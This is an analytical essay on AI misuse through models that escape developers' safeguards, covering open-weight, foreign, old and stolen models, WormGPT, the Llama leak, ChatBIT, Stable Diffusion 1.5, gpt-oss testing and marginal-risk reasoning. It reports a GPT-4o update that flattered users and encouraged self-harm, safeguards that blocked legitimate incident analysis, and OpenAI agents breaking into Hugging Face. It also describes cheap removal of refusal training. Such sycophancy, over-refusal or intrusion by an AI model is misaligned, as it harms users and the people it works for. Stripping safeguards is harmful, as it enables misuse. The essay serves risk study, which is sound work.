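# Misuse of AI systems that no developer's safeguards reach: foreign, open-weight and older models

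## Why safeguards on one model do not bind an attacker who can use another

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a computer network, running a fraud or getting help with a biological weapon. The companies that build the leading systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, try to prevent misuse by training their models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what customers ask for, and closing the accounts of people who abuse the service. But each company can do this only for its own models. Someone whom Anthropic has banned can turn to other developers' models, some of which have weak protections or protections that the user can switch off, so Anthropic's precautions may not prevent the harm.

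Whether a developer's safeguards bind an attacker depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on suitable hardware and change it by training it further. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets users reach the model only through a service, such as a chat window or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

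The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, sets out a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and paid access for programmers, to models published together with their training data and code. For misuse, the important step is the one at which the weights leave the developer's servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that a developer can update filters, revoke access or shut the system down only before that step. Publication also has real benefits. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who could never afford to train such a model, speakers of languages that the large companies neglect, and users who do not want to send sensitive data to someone else's servers.

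### What each safeguard needs

Built-in safeguards are in a model's weights, and include a trained tendency to refuse or a lack of dangerous knowledge the model would otherwise have. Service safeguards are the filters, monitoring, identity checks and bans around a hosted model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation of an open-weight model from Beijing, uses the corresponding terms "model-level" and "system-level". "Model-level safety" can also mean, more broadly, every protection attached to one particular model, whether built in or part of the service.

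| Safeguard | What the developer must control | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering: removing dangerous material before training | The training data | Survives, though a user can supply the missing material |
| Refusal training: teaching the model to decline harmful requests | The weights, during training and afterwards | Comes with the download, but the holder can remove it |
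| Input and output filters: separate programs that block harmful requests and answers | The servers that run the model | The holder can leave them out |
| Monitoring: looking for patterns of abuse | The record of what users ask | The developer has no record |
| Identity checks: finding out who the user is | Access to the service | A stranger can download without any check |
| Bans: shutting out an abuser | The user's account | There is no account to close |
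| Withdrawal: taking a dangerous model out of use | Every running copy | Ends official downloads; existing copies still run |

Filters, monitoring, identity checks and bans all depend on users reaching the model through its developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) checks an earlier set of risk rules against this condition. For models of intermediate risk, those rules relied on identity checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy the model. Publishing a model's weights removes the basis for all three. The finding is somewhat more credible because several contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its own leading models.

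Whoever downloads an open-weight model has complete control over it, as CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 shows. The agency took the weights from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without using Z.ai's hosted service. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Z.ai can guard the service it runs itself, but not a copy on somebody else's hardware. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports on a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn business customers that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply the controls that a provider would otherwise handle. An attacker running such a model can leave those controls out.

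An open-weight model's trained refusals come with its weights, but they are easy to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened beforehand, and found that they could make every one comply with harmful requests while it kept most of its general ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such removal as quick and cheap. The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights each. The team also tested models of 32 and 70 billion, but the leading open-weight models are larger still and take more hardware to modify, which affects the price of removing their safeguards more than whether it is possible. CAISI makes no exception for size when it warns that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. In *Open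 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal burdensome.

Data filtering is the exception because, as Tse and colleagues explain, nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. They call it one of the most durable defences available, but an incomplete one, since a filtered model can still work with dangerous information that a user gives it. How well filtering works in practice is a question for experiments.

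A developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall an open-weight one once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot recall. However, the UK AI Security Institute expects that taking down an open-weight model would slow its spread, and Bengio and colleagues think it would be a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though not to a motivated person who finds a copy elsewhere.

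### How a system escapes

Published weights are the most familiar way a capable model ends up beyond its developer's safeguards. There are at least four other ways, and people tend to conflate them in public debate.

A developer or hosting company may apply few safeguards, and if it is in another country, the victim's government may be unable to make it apply more. "Foreign" and "open-weight" are different properties, though people often treat them as one category because many prominent open-weight models are Chinese. gpt-oss-120b is American and open-weight. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was briefly foreign and closed. Moonshot offered access to it on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, Moonshot could in principle have monitored its users and banned them, as Anthropic does.

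The victim of an attack cannot count on a foreign AI service's monitoring for help. The company sees the attacker's requests, but it may answer to a government that has no interest in stopping the attack, or that ordered it. Its standards for what to block may also be lower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the British and American institutes, found that the model's safeguards did not keep it from attempting offensive cyber operations or the development of exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into a way in). The test is evidence of what the model would do, but it cannot show whether Moonshot, the model's developer, would have noticed a real attacker and closed the account. Which services are foreign depends on where the victim is, so a service based in San Francisco is foreign to a victim in Shanghai.

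Attackers can also use old models. If people saved a model's weights before its developer replaced or withdrew it, their copies keep working with whatever protections the model had at the time. A superseded model like this, called a legacy model, is usually weaker than current ones but may still be capable enough for the harm an attacker intends.

Attackers could also steal a model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Theft would be worse than publication in one respect, because the thief would get one of the most capable models, possibly without the mitigations that a developer builds into a model it means to publish.

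Finally, a state can train its own model. According to the same report, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so only governments and a small number of companies can do this. Other developers' refusals and bans don't restrict a government that uses its own model.

### The substitution argument

All these routes feed one argument, which is easier to assess when its assumptions are explicit. Suppose an attacker can reach several systems. For each system *i*, let *c(i)* be what it could contribute to the attack, and let *k(i)* be the cost of getting that contribution: money, hardware, skill, time, the danger of getting caught, all counted in the same units. The usable capability of the system is then

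u(i) = c(i) − k(i)

and the attacker picks the system with the highest *u*. Call that system A. Call the best system without effective safeguards B. If the developer of A now makes its safeguards perfect, A drops out and the attacker moves to B. That move is substitution. The safeguards have removed

u(A) − u(B)

and not the whole of u(A).

In an invented example with arbitrary units, model A could contribute 95 to an attack and costs 5 to use, so it is worth 90 to the attacker. Model B could contribute 85, but renting hardware and setting the model up costs 15, so it is worth 70. Perfect safeguards on A would reduce the attacker's gain by only 20, because the attacker would switch to B. A developer who claimed credit for all 90 would be ignoring that option.

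The example also shows when strengthening a safeguard is wasted effort. Safeguards are imperfect, and Bengio and colleagues report that people who try to get round them still succeed at a high rate, so it is more realistic to treat a safeguard as reducing a model's value to an attacker than as blocking its use. If a safeguard reduces A's value by 10, to 80, the attacker still chooses A. If it reduces it by 20, A and B are level. Any further reduction gains nothing against this attacker, who has already switched to B, though it may further inconvenience honest users. Honest users also switch models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on closed models misclassified Hugging Face's analysis of the attack as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators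 used open-weight models instead.

The 20 points can also decide whether an attack is possible at all, because some harms have a threshold. The safeguards on A prevent an attack that needs a system worth at least 80, but they do nothing to stop one that needs only 60. A general verdict on whether the safeguards "work" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the task.

Researchers already measure a closely related quantity. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define misuse uplift as the share of a set of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with the help of a strong, safeguarded model, minus the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly:

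Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here *T* is the set of tasks and each *r* is a success rate. Tasks that the weak model can already do therefore add nothing to the score. (Marginal risk, the measure that developers use when they decide whether to publish a model, rests on a similar subtraction: it counts only the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.)

Their results also show that an attacker can use more than one system, which my argument in symbols above leaves out.

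An attacker who combines a weak model without safeguards and a strong model with them can do more harmful work than with the weak model alone. If the combination in the invented example were worth 80, the safeguards on A would remove 10 rather than 20. In the extreme case, the attacker steals A, so B is a copy of it, and the safeguards on A make no difference beyond the money and effort needed to steal and run the copy.

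So far the argument treats B as fixed, but open-weight models improve. If A comes out in January and an open-weight model worth the same 90 to the attacker appears in October, the safeguards on A keep that level of capability from him only until October. Safeguards therefore delay this attacker by the lag, which is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well on a given test. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

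The delay recurs with each new model as long as the closed developers stay ahead. By October the maker of A may have a model worth 110, whose safeguards hold back the next 20 points. Attackers gain the same capabilities some months later. The value of those months depends on what defenders do with them, for instance whether they repair the software flaws that the new model can find. Some authors therefore call the delay preparation time, or an adaptation buffer. The lag between closed and open-weight models is an imperfect measure of this delay. An open-weight model that matches a closed one on an examination may still be worse at the harmful task, or harder to run, in which case the real delay is longer. The lag also delays attackers only if the safeguards on A hold in the meantime.

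### Who does not switch

The attacker in the formula knows every available system, compares them correctly and accepts the trouble of switching. Many people who would misuse a model are nothing like this, and the substitution argument is weakest for them.

In a second invented example, 100 people try to misuse A, and A refuses them all. Fifty give up. Twenty look for an alternative but have no hardware that could run a model of similar quality. Fifteen start to set one up and lose patience. The remaining 15 switch to B. A's safeguards have stopped 85 people, even though B was free to download.

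No published work appears to have measured these proportions, but there are reasons to expect that many attackers will keep using safeguarded models. Bengio and colleagues note that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that even filters released alongside such a model, which a user can trivially disable, are useful against unsophisticated actors. Zhang separates attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time they are willing to spend, and an attacker can fall short on any one of these. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

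The skill barrier is lower than it looks, however, because one capable team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result. Ordinary users then need only download it, as Tse and colleagues point out. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The count does not measure how good those models are, and many are probably small. But if ready-made versions raise the number of switchers in the invented example from 15 to 40, the safeguards on A stop 60 people instead of 85.

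Counting people can also overstate how much harm safeguards prevent. The people who switch models are the ones with skill, money and patience, and they are likely to do more damage. Suppose each of the 85 people who are stopped could do 1 unit of harm, and each of the 15 who switch could do 20. The total is then 385 units, and safeguards that stop 85 per cent of the people prevent about 22 per cent of the harm, leaving aside whatever the switchers lose by using a weaker model. The share of people stopped is probably the better guide for fraud or harassment, where many unskilled people each do some damage, but probably not for an attack on a power grid.

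Safeguards on one model therefore cannot prevent misuse by determined actors who have access to a good enough alternative, but they can prevent misuse by some people who lack that determination or access.

Attackers who stay on a model its developer hosts also leave traces. CBS News notes that Anthropic could ban and report people who had misused Claude partly because the model runs on a system the company oversees. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no such record. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested, except for one extremist chatbot. That is mildly reassuring, but it is hard to know who would have seen evidence of use on private hardware.

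## Older models that stayed in use: GPT-J, Llama and Stable Diffusion

People have been copying and adapting GPT-J, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Meta's first Llama models for three to five years. That is long enough to see what a developer can still do about an old model once others have the weights, and how much harm people have done with the copies.

### WormGPT

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, released the language model GPT-J in 2021. ReversingLabs, a security company, gives its size as 6 billion parameters, or weights. By July 2023, a seller on HackForums, a forum with a busy market in cybercrime tools, was offering a chatbot called WormGPT for 500 to 5,000 euros. Krebs on Security (2023) traced WormGPT to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer with a history of selling malware. He said the service had run on GPT-J from the start, but he would not discuss where its models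 came from.

EleutherAI does not appear to have tried to stop him, and it is hard to see what it could have done.

Most of the alarm about WormGPT came from one experiment. In *WormGPT*, a post for the email security company SlashNext, Kelley (2023) had the chatbot write a message pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice, and found the result very persuasive. No one sent the message to a real victim. SlashNext sells protection against this kind of fraud, and the post ended by offering readers a demonstration of its product.

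The seller told Krebs on Security that about 200 customers had paid. Some of them tried to make ransomware and phishing scams, but Krebs on Security names no victims or financial losses. Buyers were often disappointed. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* found reviews that called WormGPT an old, cheap version of ChatGPT, and some buyers accused the seller of running a scam. The seller himself conceded that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored model, or from ChatGPT with its refusals bypassed.

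He later began blocking requests about ransomware, financial crime and several other subjects, while still advertising the service on criminal forums as a source of undetectable malware. He could do this because WormGPT was a hosted service, but a customer who disliked the new rules could have downloaded GPT-J and run it himself.

WormGPT is so notorious that its name helps sell other products, and anyone can put it on a new chatbot. A later product called WormGPT is therefore not evidence that criminals still use GPT-J, or that the product works.

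### The Llama leak

Meta tried to control its first Llama model by giving the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that the offer opened on February 24, 2023 and that recipients had to accept a non-commercial licence. A week later, somebody posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan to all four sizes of the model, from 7 to 65 billion parameters.

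The link led to a torrent, a form of file sharing in which people downloading a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server from which the owner can have it removed. Other users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, where Meta could ask for their removal. On March 20 Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository that it accused of hosting the model or helping people to download it. Users had copied that repository so often that GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive also warned users against uploading the weights.

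The notice was effective on GitHub, but CyberScoop had already found that Llama was easy to get from various torrents. Meta soon began publishing later versions for anyone to download.

Early reports of the Llama leak describe no crime committed with the weights, but those reports appeared within weeks of the leak. An investigator would also have struggled to connect a crime with the leak, because text from a leaked copy looks the same as text from an authorised one.

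### ChatBIT and the licence

For its later models, Meta relied on licence terms that prohibited military use, espionage and weapons development. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had further trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions for military planners.

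It is unclear which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also names Llama 2 but links to the paper that introduced the first Llama. If the researchers used the first Llama, they may have got the weights from the leak.

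Some of the coverage exaggerated how good ChatBIT was. Tom's Hardware claimed in the headline of *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* that it reached around 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance. That figure was a rough claim by the makers of Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, about their own model. The Chinese paper reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna on automatic measures of translation and summary quality. It also gave examples, such as a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna did not. These results show that the training taught ChatBIT some military subject matter, but not that it could help plan an operation.

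Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much with only 100,000 dialogue records, when most models train on trillions of tokens (word fragments). Her comparison is a little unfair because they were adapting a model that Meta had already trained on a vast amount of text, which takes far less data. But Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

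Meta called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised. ChatBIT is therefore a documented breach of the licence, but no one has documented any harm from it. China has its own AI laboratories, so the researchers would probably have found another base model if Llama had been unavailable.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The harm is much better documented for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Runway, a New York company, published the weights on Hugging Face. Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, asked for their removal as a leak of its intellectual property, not over safety concerns. It then withdrew the request, according to the Hugging Face thread *Legal issue(s)*.

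Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, which preserves the original documentation thanks to users, limited the model to research and listed forbidden uses, including impersonating people without their consent. It also warned that the training data contained adult material and that the model was unfit for products without additional safety mechanisms. It recommended an output filter as the safety mechanism, but a private user can leave it out.

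In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it down at once and released a cleaned version eight months later. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that more than 2,000 links had been deleted. Cleaning the dataset helps with future models but does not change those already trained, so the Stanford researcher David Thiel asked for the old models to be withdrawn too.

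Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, days after a researcher at Berkeley asked why it was still public. The company called the removal a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained.

By then many people had copies, and the model remained available after Runway stopped offering it. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a copy whose digital fingerprint matches that of Runway's file, and says it keeps the model for purposes such as testing. In the Hugging Face forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user called aki0327 asked why the download had stopped working, and the answer included the address of another copy. A March 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face's *Image Generation* list shows 1.51 million downloads for that replacement and 86,500 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a much newer model. The list doesn't give a period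 for these counts, and many of the downloads are surely for legitimate art and research.

Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, reported in a case study for Partnership on AI (2024) that offenders had widely used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make abuse images. It considered the model a uniquely high risk, in part because its training data contained abuse material. In Thorn's updated sample of AI-made abuse images, 82.8 per cent looked photorealistic, up from 66 per cent in its earlier analysis. Those percentages cover images from any model, so they do not measure Stable Diffusion 1.5's contribution to the rise.

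GZERO Media (2024) reported US federal charges against a Wisconsin man who allegedly made about 13,000 images with Stable Diffusion and add-ons. The report does not identify the version of Stable Diffusion.

### Retiring a closed model

The developer of a closed model can switch it off, all at once or in stages. In October 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT but kept it in its API, which lets programmers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. A fraudster with an API account could still misuse GPT-5.5, but OpenAI can apply its newest filters to the model. When OpenAI ends API access too, nobody outside the company will be able to run GPT-5.5 unless they have stolen the weights.

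A private copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets none of this later protection. It does get later improvements.

### How an old model improves

People can do more with archived model weights over time, even though the file itself stays the same. In the formula u = c − k from the previous section, further training and better tools raise *c*, the model's contribution to an attack, and cheaper hardware lowers *k*, the cost of using the model.

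Cheung describes how Chinese researchers adapted Llama models with low-rank adaptation, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers that adjust the model's answers. Suppose one layer of a model is a table of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, or 25 million in all. The technique might add two tables, one of 5,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 5,000. Together they hold 80,000 numbers, about 0.3 per cent as many, so training them takes much less computing power than retraining the layer. The model keeps its general abilities and learns the vocabulary and facts of a new field.

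Adding other software can also make an older model more useful. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned Chinese aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose the overall settings for jamming enemy radar and a second program, which learned by trial and error, to make rapid adjustments. The combination scored about 25 to 31 per cent higher on their measure of successful jamming. The researchers tested it only in simulation and set the scoring themselves, but they got the gain from a model that Meta had trained for general use.

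Running the model also gets cheaper. Llama 13B has 13 billion weights, which take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, more than most gaming graphics cards can hold. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts that to 6.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary card, usually with a small loss of quality. This lets more people run the model even if hardware prices don't fall, and when prices do fall, the cost drops further.

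A developer who tests a model before release therefore measures what it can do with that year's training methods and tools. Later methods and tools can improve the model enough to matter for a decision about release, as with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which improved on its predecessor using the same base model.

However, an old model improved in these ways seldom catches up with newer ones, which start from a higher level and can be improved by the same methods. More training on a narrow subject can teach a small model the right terms, but probably not how to complete a long and difficult task. WormGPT's customers ran into this limit, and a security specialist interviewed by ITPro thought that such tools wrote simple malware and phishing messages that a decent hacker could produce without them.

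Old models therefore matter most for harms that require little capability. A fraudulent email need only be fluent and plausible, and if it fools one recipient in a thousand, the sender may still make money. The point is even clearer for abusive images, because the image itself is the harm. An offender whose model can make one does not need a better model, so advances in AI do not make Stable Diffusion 1.5 less dangerous. A weak model from 2021 is little threat to a well-defended network, however, because a mistake at one step can ruin the whole break-in.

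### What licences and takedowns achieved

Cheung calls Meta's licence terms "paper tigers". That seems fair in the case of China's army, since the researchers named Llama in published papers and evidently did not fear Meta's lawyers. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, likewise describes enforcing the military ban as a challenge. The terms were useful against businesses that Meta could sue and that had something to lose, though these were never the main worry. For example, Meta requires services with more than 700 million users to request a separate licence, and a company of that size has good reason to comply.

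Takedowns probably did somewhat more than licences, because they affect people who would never read a licence. Someone who looked for Llama on GitHub in late March 2023 would have found fewer copies than a week earlier, and some people give up when they find a dead link. Takedowns delayed anyone willing to use a torrent or ask on a forum by only minutes or hours.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a poor test of how well removal could work, though, because only the publisher withdrew the model and Hugging Face kept hosting other people's copies. Finding the file would have taken more effort if all the large repositories had refused it.

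To remove models effectively, the hosts would have to act together and give little warning. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people and gave users a short time before removing the models. According to 404 Media, users organised an archiving effort and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

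## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the argument from models already available

OpenAI tried to find out what people could do with its open-weight language models before releasing them, whereas Meta and Runway learned what strangers would do with theirs only after the weights were public. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger model for biological and cyber misuse and measured how capable it became. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

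### Training a model for misuse before release

Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated the danger from how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. They wanted to know how capable such an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b.

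OpenAI imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain a model heavily but could not build an equally good one from scratch. It then took the attacker's role, using its own best training methods. It reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without much loss of general ability. It then trained one version further in biology, with access to web search, and another on hacking exercises.

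To see what gpt-oss would add to the models anyone could already download, the team compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the "High" level in its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model that reaches High must have stronger safeguards before release. In biology, High means that the model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. If gpt-oss was still less capable than o3 after retraining, it should be below High too.

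The biology scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss | Best of the other open-weight models | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print (multiple choice) | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long answers about biological threats | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 39.2 | 54 |
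| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 32.2 | above o3 |

An open-weight model's refusal rate is a poor guide to what the model can do. On the long-answer test, the version OpenAI meant to release scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored far above the experts. It still scored well below them on the two tests of troubleshooting experiments.

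Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. An attacker may therefore be able to get much of that gain without spending millions of dollars.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. So the claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 holds for most of OpenAI's own tests but not clearly for SecureBio's.

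Retraining barely improved gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. Its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. gpt-oss mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

The team concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance it.

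Zhang later cited the study as evidence that gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage points below o3 on the test of practical knowledge, and that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 were comparable. The 1.2 points match the table, although the text of OpenAI's paper puts the retrained model one point above o3. Either difference is small enough to be noise. But the figure describes the retrained model, not the one OpenAI released, and it comes from one of the tests on which gpt-oss and o3 were closest; on protocol errors the gap was 11 points. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored only 68.7 on the test of practical knowledge, so of the two Chinese models, Kimi K2 alone was comparable.

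### How far the test can be trusted

A real attacker might do better than OpenAI did, despite the word "worst-case" in the paper's title. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple. Under OpenAI's own framework, any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because techniques keep improving.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably errs in the opposite direction, by overestimating what gpt-oss would add. OpenAI did not retrain those models or give them the same tools, so it likely underestimated what they could do.

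OpenAI had also removed hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. This had little visible effect, as gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Casper and colleagues note that filtering has worked much better elsewhere and suggest that the details of how a developer filters may matter a great deal.

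METR (2025), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request.

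METR's main remaining concern was the definition of High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check most of the claim that gpt-oss was below o3, but not the claim that o3 was below High. o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except the test of protocol errors. Its placement below High therefore depended a good deal on that test and on how OpenAI weighed it.

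METR also points out that the analysis leaves out anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for honest reasons and publish the resulting model, which an attacker could then retrain.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss required only that the release add little to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the best-known version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask an analyst to identify the threat, including the attacker, and then to estimate how much of that risk exists without open-weight models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst needs these answers to say how much risk a release adds. They also ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, and how uncertain all these estimates are.

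The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, reasoned similarly in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It compared their risks with those of closed models and other technologies, and found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models at that time. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to be ready to act if the evidence changed. Zhang observes that there is still no clear mechanism for doing so.

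The comparison is sensible, within limits. Without it, a government might ban a model for supplying information that people can find with any search engine, and lose the model's benefits for almost no gain in safety.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI defined the biological threat fairly well and measured the existing risk by testing three other open-weight models. It did much less to assess existing defences, and its paper doesn't estimate, for example, how often DNA suppliers would stop a dangerous order. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged how much risk a model adds by test scores alone, although a model that is easier to retrain or makes fewer errors could add more risk than its scores indicate.

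OpenAI's researchers also explain that they gave the comparison with existing models more weight than in previous OpenAI releases, because the company cannot intervene effectively once the weights are public. That inability to intervene is a reason to test the retrained model, but it is equally a reason to worry about the total risk, since nobody can take back a release that later turns out to have raised that total too far.

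### Many small steps

In an invented example, novices begin to succeed at a dangerous task once a model scores 55 on a test. The best model anyone can download scores 40. Companies publish a model if it scores no more than 4 points above the best one available.

| Release | Score | Added to the previous best | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 48 | 4 | 8 |
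| Third | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 56 | 4 | 16 |

Every release passes, and after the fourth, novices can do the dangerous task. Nobody considered the total rise of 16 points, let alone approved it. The rule limits how much each release can raise the score but not the number of releases, so *n* releases can raise it by 4*n* points.

Measurement error makes this worse. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so four companies in a row could each honestly report that their model was not clearly better than the one before it.

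The baseline can also move while a company is still testing. SecureBio's analysis of gpt-oss left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because they were released after it was finished. The change is much larger over a longer period. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues placed every model they had tested well below High in cybersecurity. A year later, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI thought its forthcoming model Astra might have reached Critical, the level above High. Astra is closed, but the open-weight models that follow it will be compared with whatever is downloadable by then.

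Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach the High or Critical level without any one of them being a clear jump. They conclude that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound.

A defender of the marginal-risk argument can reply that the company behind the fourth release still faces the same choice. The third model is already public, so holding back the fourth would prevent only the last 4 points, and might not do even that if a competitor published a similar model a month later. Honest users, including people who defend networks or study AI safety, would go without a better model. Defences may also improve between releases, so a higher score need not mean more harm. Finally, a careful analyst would measure harm instead of test scores, and would therefore notice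 that the fourth release takes novices past the point at which they succeed.

I think most of this is right about the fourth company alone, but it does not justify the rule. The fourth release looks harmless only because the first three were allowed, and each of those companies could have made the same argument about the releases before its own. The last part of the reply also assumes that someone knows where the danger point is. The example sets it at 55, but in biology nobody knows what score would mean a novice could succeed, so a company could cross the line without noticing, and the mistake would be permanent.

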